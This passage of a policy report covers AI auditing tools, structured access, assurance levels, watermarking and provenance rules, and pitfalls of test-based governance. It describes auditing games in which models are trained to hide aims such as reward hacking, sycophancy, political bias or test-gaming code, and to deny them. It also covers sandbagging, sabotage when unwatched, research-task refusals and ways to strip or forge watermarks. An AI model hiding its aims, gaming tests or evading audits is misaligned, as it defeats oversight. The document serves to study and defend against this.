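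UK AISI made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research, according to Anthropic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to do some of the work. UK AISI cautions that the method might not catch a sophisticated model that commits sabotage only when confident of success.

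Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation, so that people would see the results as neutral. This prevents Anthropic from adjusting the tests to favour its own models. However, Petri still needs capable models to act as auditor and judge, and AI developers own the most capable ones. Outside auditors can reduce their dependence on any one developer's model by using judges from several companies and comparing their scores with human scores, but both precautions reduce the savings.

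### Reading the transcripts

Transluce notes that a single transcript from a test of an AI agent can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 15 hours to read one with 300,000 tokens, assuming three-quarters of a word per token.

Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains how its tool Docent uses a language model to check each transcript separately against a rubric, for example to see whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist. Docent also groups similar results. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* introduces a comparable open-source tool that AISI built with Meridian Labs. The tool's "scanners" can search thousands of transcripts in parallel for refusals, failed commands or signs that the model knew it was in a test.

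Searching the transcripts of an AI agent's evaluation can change the verdict by exposing software bugs that made the agent fail or shortcuts that let it succeed. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, describes how it used search tools to find and fix cheating in its own evaluations.

False alarms do less harm when a scanner picks out transcripts for an auditor to read than when it gives a verdict on a whole model. If 20 of 10,000 transcripts show an agent hiding a mistake, a scanner that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 18 real cases and about 100 false alarms. The auditor can then find those 18 cases by reading about 118 transcripts instead of 10,000.

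Finding what the scanner missed is much harder. If the auditor reads 300 of the unflagged transcripts at random and finds nothing, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged ones contain the behaviour. There could still be almost 100 cases among the remaining 9,882. AISI advises users to check each scanner against human judgements, from several people if the question is subjective. An auditor who does this can rely on a scanner to find examples, but not to prove that a rare behaviour never occurs.

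### Searching for a hidden aim

A model might behave well in every test and still have an aim that its developer didn't intend. To study whether auditors could discover such an aim, researchers run auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden aim and others try to find it. In a 2025 game, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system that rewards models during training, then trained it not to reveal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing about the aim, and three found it. The fourth could only query the model and had no access to its weights or training data.

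*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions another auditing game, in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose. Both results support giving auditors deeper access. But such games need expert volunteers, who can't play the same game twice because they learn the answer the first time.

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the search as often as researchers like. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of an open-weight model from Meta. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The investigating agent, which ran on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a target and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted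 as a success if any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of target and set of tools.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and "honesty steering" | 22.3% |
| Chat and many machine-written openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |

The best tools didn't look inside the model. One makes the target write the user's side of a conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues had trained some targets to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and to treat everybody else normally. When these targets wrote the user's messages, they made up users who said they worked at Anthropic. This clue helped the agent find the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the less resistant targets. No interpretability tool helped the agent find this behaviour.

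Interpretability tools had mixed results. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally matching a recognisable concept. In one target that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, it revealed features related to AI governance, and the agent's successes rose from one in 16 runs to eight. But two of the black-box tools raised them to 15. Across the easiest group of targets, the interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On targets with stronger training against disclosure, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone.

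Honesty steering adds a pattern to the model's internal activity that is meant to make it more truthful. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Sometimes a tool produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. For example, one target cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder found features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

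Even the 58% success rate overstates how useful the agents are, since a successful run may include nine wrong guesses along with the right one. If an agent finds a behaviour in one run out of 16, an auditor who pools all the runs has 160 guesses to check. Because every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, the results also don't show how often an agent would report one in a model that has none.

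A more capable agent might do better, but Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the behaviours they implanted may be easier to find than ones that develop naturally. For now, an auditor should treat interpretability results as leads and try to confirm them by watching what the model does. Interpretability tools rarely save money, because they require the most sensitive kind of access and a lot of expert work. They may be worth the expense where querying the model is not enough, as with models that deliberately underperform.

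### Analysis without taking the weights away

Developers fear that an auditor could leak or lose a model's weights. Structured access keeps the weights on the developer's server. The auditor sends a request, such as "show the internal activity for this prompt", and the server runs it and returns only the result. The developer can also give auditors temporary accounts, log everything they do and keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised reading room. Other industries already use such safeguards.

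Some results can still reveal secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out that an auditor may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design from token probabilities. Internal activity and training signals could reveal more. A developer can limit the number of requests, but then the auditor can't investigate as thoroughly.

The auditor also has to trust that the developer's server is running the right model. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking this with a statistical signature. For instance, an auditor could send the same prompts to the audited model and the public one and compare how often each gives particular answers. A clear difference would need an explanation, though an ordinary update could be the cause.

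A trusted execution environment could release only a test's score and keep everything else secret. Charnock and colleagues note that these environments currently require everyone to be online at the same time. They also expect that privacy tools will have to handle large computations more efficiently before companies can use them reliably at scale. This arrangement suits a fixed test better than an open-ended investigation, because an auditor who receives only a score can't read a strange answer and decide what to ask next.

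All these methods mainly limit the losses from exposed secrets. They may make the audit itself more expensive, since somebody has to build the interface, supervise it and approve new kinds of analysis. That can still be worthwhile if the developer would otherwise refuse access.

### How much assurance is enough?

A company can advertise that it has passed an audit whether the auditor spent a week testing its chatbot or a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference clear. AALs describe how confident an auditor can be about the company as a whole, whereas Charnock and colleagues' access levels describe what an evaluator can see, mostly of a single model.

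| Level | Typical length | What the auditor does | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Tests one system by querying it, reads selected documents and interviews key staff | Available, with early pilots completed |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Repeats some internal tests, examines computing and decision records, and interviews staff across the company | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
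| AAL-3 | Several years | Has white-box access to all models and may investigate any concern | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Monitors systems, hardware and management closely enough to detect active deception | Not yet feasible |

Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find honest mistakes but are less likely to expose fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

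Sampling keeps AAL-2 audits affordable because the auditor repeats only some of the company's internal tests. If the company has misreported 10% of its results, an auditor who repeats 20 tests chosen at random has an 88% chance of picking at least one with a false result. The auditor will recognise a false result only if it differs from the repeated result by more than chance could explain. As with recomputation, the company must not be able to predict which tests the auditor will choose.

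With these levels, people could also avoid paying for more assurance than they need. An insurer might accept AAL-1 for a writing assistant but insist on AAL-2 for a system that runs hospital equipment. Choosing the right level for a given risk still takes judgement, though, and the companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to choose a low one.

### Are auditors or tools scarcer?

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, which gives auditors and toolmakers a deadline. If ten companies each needed ten auditors for six months, the work would take 50 person-years annually, far less than financial auditing takes. But these auditors need to understand AI evaluation, computer security and corporate management, and many of the people who know frontier models best work for the developers. Brundage and colleagues also want a waiting period for people who move between developers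 and audit firms, which would protect auditors' independence but reduce the number of available auditors at first.

Tools can replace only part of the work. If building tests and reading transcripts account for 40% of an audit's cost, and software cuts that part by 90%, the whole audit becomes 36% cheaper. Interviews, document checks and arguments about what the evidence means still take as long as before. AuditBench suggests that even good tools need a skilled user, since the agent using them often had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion or none.

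Automation should help most between yearly audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and settings. A yearly audit alone could therefore be out of date for most of the year. They would keep slow, expensive reviews for things that change slowly, such as how managers make decisions. Software would monitor the model continuously, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger a further review.

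A registry such as California's can help companies find an auditor, but it can't ensure competence unless somebody sets conditions for entry and removes auditors who do poor work. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors" that would set standards and could revoke accreditation. It would be modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

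For audits that are feasible today, qualified and independent people are probably scarcer than tools. AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits lack tools as well as people, so hiring more auditors wouldn't be enough to rule out deliberate deception by a company.

Access may limit auditors even more than time or software. Even with excellent software, a team can do little in a week if it can only send queries to the model. If Charnock and colleagues are right that AL2 access is already practical, a law or contract could provide it, along with the full 20 days, before researchers finish any new tools.

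## Can AI-generated content be traced to its source?

Someone who sees a picture of a politician on social media may not know where it came from. There are three main ways to find out. Signed metadata attached to a file records its origin and edits. A watermark hides a signal in the content itself. A classifier looks for patterns typical of AI in content that carries no mark.

The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the method. A valid signature shows who vouched for a file and that nobody has altered it since. A watermark can be strong evidence that a particular system produced the content. A classifier only estimates how likely it is that some AI system produced it. None of these methods can show whether a picture is misleading. For example, a genuine photograph of one protest can appear with a caption about another.

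### Signing a file

The leading standard for signed metadata is C2PA, named after the industry group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. In a simplified case, an AI company's image generator supports the standard:

1. The generator writes a record that gives the name of the system, the time, and the fact that AI made the picture.
2. It adds a hash of the picture to the record and signs the record with the company's private key.
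3. A designer crops the picture in an editing program that also supports C2PA. The program writes a new record, which contains a hash of the cropped picture and refers back to the old record, and signs it with its own key.
4. A newspaper's software checks both signatures and calculates the hash of the picture it received. If this matches the hash in the latest record, nobody has changed the picture since the designer cropped it.

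If somebody then alters the picture in a program that doesn't support C2PA, the hashes no longer match. The newspaper can tell that the picture has changed, but not whether somebody replaced a face or only adjusted the brightness. It also has to decide whose signatures to trust, since a valid signature can accompany a false statement.

A more ordinary problem is losing the record by accident. *SynthID-Image* (2025), a paper on Google's image watermark, notes that this often happens to metadata. For example, a social media platform may drop it when converting an upload to a smaller file. The newspaper then receives a picture with no record, so no check fails and the picture looks the same as one that nobody signed.

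TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* describes C2PA's remedy, called durable Content Credentials. Somebody stores a copy of the record in a separate database, and a checker finds it through an invisible watermark in the picture or a fingerprint of the picture's appearance. Unlike a hash, this fingerprint hardly changes when the picture is resized. The remedy adds costs, because somebody has to maintain the database for as long as people might want to check the picture.

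### The green-list watermark

Plain text can't carry metadata once somebody has copied and pasted it, so a mark has to be in the words themselves. A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a score and then picking one of the likelier tokens. In 2023 Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed adding a hidden preference to this choice. *WaterJudge* (2024) explains how it works:

1. A hash function uses the previous token to split the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list".
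2. The generator adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token, which makes it more likely to pick one.
3. It repeats this for every token, with new lists each time.
4. A detector that knows the function recreates the lists and counts the green tokens in the text.

The detector doesn't need the model, so running it takes little compute. Readers don't notice the preference for words from one list because the lists keep changing and both contain plenty of ordinary words.

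Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a text has 200 tokens. A person writing without knowledge of the lists would use about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), which is √50 or about 7. If the detector counts 130, the text's z-score, the number of standard deviations above the expected count, is

z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

Unmarked text would score this high by chance about once in 90,000 times.

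These odds are approximate. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) uses the binomial distribution instead, which gives about 1 in 75,000 for this example. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that detectors based on z-scores produce more false positives in practice than the formula predicts. Both calculations treat each token as separate evidence, but a text that repeats a phrase also repeats the green tokens in it.

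Even at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 90,000, a platform that checked 10 million unmarked posts a day would wrongly flag about 110 of them. If it ran 50 companies' detectors on every post, it would wrongly flag about 5,500, unless it raised the cut-off. A platform that wants to recognise every generator's watermark therefore needs a stricter cut-off than a company looking only for its own.

### Short, predictable and edited texts

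With a half-green vocabulary, the z-score depends on the length of the text as follows:

z = (2g − 1) × √n

where g is the share of green tokens and n is the number of tokens. The 200-token example has a green share of 65%. A 50-token text with the same share scores only 2.1, which unmarked text would reach about once in 60 times. To reach a score of 4, the cut-off in *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (2025), the text would need about 180 tokens.

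A larger bonus would make shorter texts detectable. If 80% of the tokens were green, a text of about 45 tokens would be enough to reach a score of 4. But a large bonus makes the writing worse, because the model picks green words over better ones. Some texts also leave hardly any room to favor green words, such as when a model has to quote the opening of a constitution and can't swap a red word for a green one.

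Editing also weakens the signal. If someone rewrites the second half of the 200-token text, the expected number of green tokens falls from 130 to 115 and the score falls to 2.1. A detector may therefore miss a student who heavily revises an AI draft, even though it would catch the same draft unedited.

A watermark can also carry over to models trained on watermarked text. In *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks*, the original text scored about 20 for the watermark and the output of models trained on it scored about 6, still above the cut-off for detection. A developer might use this to show that a rival had trained a model on its outputs. It would also help a regulator work out whether a small model had learned from a larger one, which training compute alone doesn't reveal.

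### SynthID

Google's SynthID is a family of watermarks for text, images, audio and video. In the image version, an encoder program adds an invisible pattern to the finished picture, and a matching decoder looks for it. Because this doesn't change how the picture is generated, Google can use it with any image generator, but the encoder has to be fast and must not visibly damage the picture. The pattern can carry a short message, which Google can adapt to different models and users. Google also had to decide when the decoder should give no answer because the evidence is unclear.

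By October 2025, Google had used its SynthID watermark on more than ten billion images and video frames, according to *SynthID-Image*. The text version draws several candidate tokens and uses secret scores to choose among them in a knockout tournament. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024) reports Google's trial on nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot, in which users rated marked and unmarked responses about equally.

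These are Google's own results. They show that a company can watermark a popular service without annoying its users, which is good evidence that marking is practical for a large developer. They don't show how often the mark remains detectable after people share and edit the content or try to remove the mark.

Other companies are adopting SynthID. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners in promoting compatible watermarking tools. If several large developers use one system, a newspaper needs fewer detectors but also depends more on Google. A weakness in the system would also affect all those developers at once.

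### Guessing without a mark

A classifier learns from examples of human and AI-made content which features tend to distinguish the two. It is the only one of the three methods that can be used when the generator's developer doesn't cooperate.

A classifier's mistakes are also the hardest to control. Researchers can estimate a watermark's false-positive rate from how the mark works, but a classifier's rate depends on whose writing it examines. A classifier trained mostly on native speakers' essays may mistake a non-native speaker's simpler sentences for AI output. Newer generators may also produce text that looks less like the AI-written examples the classifier learned from.

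In 2023 OpenAI withdrew a classifier for detecting AI-written text because it was too inaccurate. In the company's own tests, it flagged 26% of AI-written texts and 9% of human-written ones. If a university had used it on 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, it would have flagged 26 of the AI-written essays and 81 of the human-written ones, so more than three-quarters of the flags would have been wrong. A better classifier, with rates of 90% and 1%, would still wrongly flag nine essays while correctly flagging 90. That may be acceptable if a teacher then talks to each flagged student, but not if students fail on the classifier's result alone.

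According to the law firm PLMJ, the EU's code of practice on marking AI content allows only specialists to search for watermarks in free-form text or run forensic analysis on unmarked content. Specialists are more likely to treat a doubtful result as a reason to investigate further.

### How well do marks survive?

*SB 1000* (June 2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill to amend the state's law, described watermarking as "in its infancy". It reported that people can remove watermarks fairly easily with common software, and can also add false AI marks to genuine content. This doesn't apply equally to every system, since developers design newer watermarks to survive everyday changes such as compression, although deliberate attacks are much harder to survive.

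The European Commission has not identified any single marking technique that meets the AI Act's standards, according to Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*. It therefore expects companies to combine several. A watermark may remain after metadata is lost, and signed metadata can hold details that don't fit in a watermark. Using both helps when one is lost by accident, but somebody determined to deceive people may defeat both.

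Even if watermarks were impossible to remove, some AI-generated content would not have them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own computer and switch off the marking software, and the developer can't stop them. Some developers will never add marks, perhaps because they operate in countries that don't require them. Content generated before marking began will also be unmarked.

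A missing mark is weak evidence that a picture is authentic. Suppose 400 of 1,000 pictures come from AI, their generators marked 280 of them, and 56 of those marks have since disappeared. A detector finds the remaining 224. Of the 776 pictures without a detectable mark, 176 still come from AI, so a missing mark lowers the chance that a picture came from AI only from 40% to 23%. It is even weaker evidence when a picture is intended to deceive, because its maker had a reason to choose a generator that adds no mark.

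### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the AI Act sets separate duties for providers, which build generative systems, and deployers, which use them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* explains that providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible". Deployers must label deepfakes, and they must label AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

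The duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, changed the timetable for marking (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December to comply (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). Newer systems had to comply immediately. The Commission had originally proposed a delay until February 2027 (CMS, *Digital omnibus on AI*). The maximum fines are the same as for providers of general-purpose models, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*.

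A voluntary code of practice, published in June, turns the legal duty into technical steps. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) sets out the main ones for providers:

- They normally need at least two layers of machine-readable marking, such as signed metadata and a watermark.
- Free-form text needs only one layer. Providers must watermark it if it is longer than 200 tokens.
- They must offer a detector, usually free of charge. Small providers may charge heavy users a reasonable fee, but regulators, journalists, researchers and some others always have free access.
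- By 2 February 2027 they must make their watermark detectors interoperable, so that people don't have to try each company's detector in turn.

The 200-token limit is close to the 180 tokens that a green-list watermark needed in the example above, but another watermark could need more or fewer.

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, and the European Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content* says roughly half were small and recent companies. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories to the section for providers. The Commission has also written guidelines on Article 50. It approved their content in July, but its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*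 (2026) says they will apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages.

### California's second attempt

California's AI Transparency Act passed in 2024 and took effect in August 2026. On 30 September 2026, the governor signed SB 1000, which rewrote much of the act with immediate effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains the changes.

The law originally covered only generative systems with more than a million monthly users. It now covers systems of any size that are publicly accessible in California. Providers must still put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio where technically feasible, and the disclosure must follow or work with widely recognised industry standards. They must also offer a free tool for checking the disclosure, but they may now use another company's tool, which should help newly covered small developers.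 Providers still don't have to mark text.

SB 1000 also removed a duty to offer users a visible label. The bill's author argued that such labels could make people assume that anything unlabelled was authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which otherwise supported the changes, objected that a visible label is still the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from. Both arguments have merit, and the choice depends partly on how much content is labelled. If only a tenth of AI-made pictures were labelled, assuming that an unlabelled picture was authentic would usually be harmless for holiday photographs but dangerous for political ones.

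Marking can also expose private information. Disability Rights California pointed out that some people who can't speak use AI voices in everyday conversation. An AI mark could misrepresent their own words as synthetic and reveal their disability. The final law exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology until January 2029. It also generally prohibits checking tools from revealing personal information without consent.

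The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) also requires large online platforms, from January 2027, to look for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, show users what they find and, where technically feasible, not knowingly remove it. This directly addresses the problem of lost metadata. Websites that offer models for download must not knowingly provide ones that fail to add the required disclosures. This closes part of the open-weight gap, but users can still change the software after downloading it.

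| Date | Place | What begins to apply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Labels on deepfakes and certain texts; marking by new systems |
| 2 August 2026 | California | Original AI Transparency Act |
| 30 September 2026 | California | SB 1000 |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | Marking by systems on the market before August |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Duties for large platforms and model-hosting websites |
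| 2 February 2027 | EU (code of practice) | Interoperable watermark detectors |
| 1 January 2028 | California | Hidden disclosures, on by default, in new cameras, phones and recorders |

### Did standards make the rules cheaper?

Having a standard for signed metadata probably did lower the cost of governance. California could tell platforms to read records that follow the standard, so it didn't have to invent a format. If 20 platforms wanted to read records from 50 generators, each of the 70 companies would have to implement the standard only once, whereas without a common format they might need up to 1,000 separate connections. Freshfields notes that existing standards also cover the signed metadata required by the EU code.

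The EU's requirement to mark AI-generated content began to apply six months before the code's deadline for interoperable watermark detectors. The code doesn't set a common method for making them interoperable. Providers can use a standard way of querying each other's detectors, a public signal in the content that identifies the right detector, a shared detection service, or something comparable. *WaterJudge* suggests that models that divide text into tokens in the same way could share one watermark. But a detector that anyone can run would require the watermarking function to be widely known, which would make the watermark easier to forge.

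The California committee noted that it is far less clear how to watermark text than images or video, and the state doesn't require text watermarks. The EU does require them, but it had to exclude short texts and limit who can use the less reliable detectors. This is another case of legislators relying on a technique that researchers hadn't finished developing.

California's quick rewrite is also evidence that the first law came too early. SB 1000's author said the first law no longer described the leading technologies accurately. He also warned that generators might add marks that platforms weren't required to read, although according to TechInformed's summary, the first law already referred to accepted industry standards. Companies that had prepared for August had to revisit their work in October.

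Both governments reduced this problem by requiring marks only as far as technically feasible. Unlike an automatability trigger, a feasibility clause requires companies to do what they can now and more as the tools improve. But it creates uncertainty, because a company and a regulator may disagree about what is feasible.

The EU code reduces that uncertainty for companies that sign it, because they can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't sign have to justify their methods to authorities that may each assess them separately. This benefit comes from the code's legal recognition and doesn't require better watermarks. Google signed, but Massin complained on its behalf that extra rules could confuse people with overlapping labels while the technology is still changing.

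Early rules may also have helped developers adopt common practices. The chairs of the EU working group on marking said that California's law played an "instrumental role" in shaping their rules, according to the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*. A company can therefore use much of the same work on marking images, audio and video in California and the EU. Without a legal deadline, rival developers would have had less reason to agree on how to check one another's marks.

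Officials can already check cheaply whether a provider marks the pictures its system generates. They can generate a few hundred pictures and run the detector on each one, without seeing the model's weights or the company's records. But this works only for generators they know about, and it doesn't test whether the marks remain after people share the pictures.

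## Could these tools make governance worse?

Some tools fail, as when somebody strips out a watermark. A tool that works as designed can still leave the public worse off because of how companies and governments use it.

### False reassurance

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises behind many arguments that a model is safe because it passed its tests. The first is that a model probably can't cause harm with a capability it didn't show in testing. The second is that evaluators will see warning signs before a dangerous capability appears.

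The first premise fails if testers don't bring out the model's full abilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites researchers who improved performance on a set of cybersecurity tests up to 20-fold, partly by giving the model tools and letting it reason in writing. A tester who hadn't tried these methods would have reported the lower score in good faith. Safety training can also hide an ability without removing it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) warns that inexpensive further training can restore suppressed abilities.

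*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, concluded that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that evaluations are now almost universal but vary greatly in rigour, and that auditing is still immature.

A weak test can do more harm than no test if people take fewer precautions with models that pass. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous. Suppose each of the 20 would cause a disaster if its developer took no precautions, and that precautions prevent four in five of these disasters. If developers take precautions with every model, there will be about 4 disasters. If a regulator instead bans the models that fail a test and lets developers drop precautions for the rest, every dangerous model that the test misses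 will cause a disaster. A test that misses 2 dangerous models would therefore reduce the number of disasters to 2, while one that misses 10 would increase it to 10.

A good safety record can mislead people in the same way. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches helped lead engineers to neglect warnings before the tenth. Nine successes in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 28%.

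The best reply is that testers should say exactly what a result establishes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) accepts many criticisms of safety tests but denies that they are nearly worthless. It compares them to early drug trials, in which officials treated a lack of observed side effects in a few patients as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, governments began to require trials large enough to detect harm, with plans registered in advance. A tester who sees no successful attack can put an upper limit on the likely success rate under the conditions tested, but can't conclude that the model is safe.

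This would make test reports more honest, but a company could still advertise only that it passed. It isn't clear how much this affects politics, since none of these works shows that passed tests have made legislators less willing to act.

### Waiting for the science

Researchers who publish long lists of unsolved problems also give opponents of regulation an argument for delaying it. Casper and his co-authors compare recent calls for "evidence-based AI policy" with earlier campaigns against regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. Members of Congress used similar language in 2024 when they opposed California's SB 1047, and the governor called for an approach based on empirical evidence when he vetoed it.

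The comparison with the tobacco industry is a useful warning about motives. Casper and colleagues point out that a prominent article on evidence-based AI policy didn't disclose that five of its 17 authors had industry ties. But similar wording doesn't make the argument equally bad. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so the tobacco industry was disputing strong evidence. The evidence for some of the worst suspected harms from AI is much weaker.

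Casado (2024) argues in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* that governments should keep to existing law until they understand AI's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Otherwise, he says, they will waste effort on the wrong problems. He recalls that many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, and says that far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security threats. People had also feared that deepfakes would skew the 2024 US presidential election, but he saw no meaningful example of this.

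Casado is a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Fortune (2024) reported that he acknowledged his bias as an investor. His warning about false alarms is reasonable, but his examples concern models much weaker than those of 2026.

His standard is also hard to meet without some regulation, because companies hold much of the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes, according to Casper and his co-authors. They also say that lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could use in court.

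Academic research can't fill the gap quickly. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. Among the papers they could score, the median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best public model at the time of testing, on an index of general capability. That lag is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year. Most papers didn't give test dates, so many of the dates are estimates. Among 746 papers that did, the median lag was 3.52 points. Either way, an official who waits for published studies will mostly read about models that newer ones have surpassed.

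Casper and his co-authors therefore distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Scientific uncertainty can justify postponing a ban, but it is also a reason to require registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports, because these produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 such measures. As of February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

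This answers much of Casado's argument, because a government can collect evidence before it restricts anything. The answer is weaker for process rules that are expensive to follow. Casper and his co-authors call the cost of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", which is fair for a registration form but not for a long outside audit.

### How missing standards delayed an EU rule

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, show how missing tools can delay a rule. Most of these rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards were late. According to CMS, the European Commission proposed to start the rules only once standards or other guidance were available. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* notes that the proposal also set final dates in case the standards took too long.

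Henna Virkkunen, a Commission vice-president, said the aim of the delay was to have support tools ready, not to back down, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Legislators give a similar reason in the amending law's preamble, saying that late standards and unfinished national arrangements made compliance more burdensome than expected (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*).

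The final law set fixed compliance dates instead of tying them to standards (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Stand-alone systems must comply from December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and systems built into products from August 2028 (Pala, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, 2026).

For some systems the delay could be permanent. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, notes that the rules generally don't cover systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless somebody substantially changes those systems later. An employer could therefore indefinitely keep using hiring software sold in November 2027. This also gives companies a reason to release risky systems before the deadline.

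Finished standards would have removed the official reason for the delay, which supports building tools early. But they might not have prevented the delay, because companies were also lobbying for relief. Soares cites an analysis by two campaign groups that found 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. The delay also didn't satisfy people who think the rules demand too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only gained time.

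### Locking in the wrong measure

Once a law names a metric, companies have a reason to raise their score in the cheapest way. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) reports that scores on safety benchmarks often rise simply because models become more capable. A company can then present ordinary progress as progress on safety, which critics call "safetywashing". Suppose a law requires a safety score of 80 and a company's model scores 70. The company could improve its safeguards, or it could train a larger model that understands the questions better and might pass even if it is more dangerous than the first.

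Companies may also fix only the part of a problem that the test measures. Casper and his co-authors note that developers can fairly easily train a model not to make openly hostile statements about a group of people. Models trained this way still show subtler biases in the words and ideas they associate with different groups, which a benchmark that counted only hostile statements would miss.

A metric becomes harder to replace as people come to rely on it. Companies buy software and train staff to meet it, and officials want to compare this year's results with last year's. Letting an agency update the metric helps only if the agency does so. As of April 2026, the European Commission had not yet updated its compute threshold.

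Casper and his co-authors still defend thresholds based on compute and cost, because governments can't yet evaluate risk well enough to use something better. They would accept a crude measure for registration, where a mistake leads to some unnecessary paperwork, but would want a careful cost-benefit analysis before using one to ban a model. This is a sensible compromise, as long as legislators don't later attach heavier duties to the same threshold because it is already in the law.

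### Surveillance and market power

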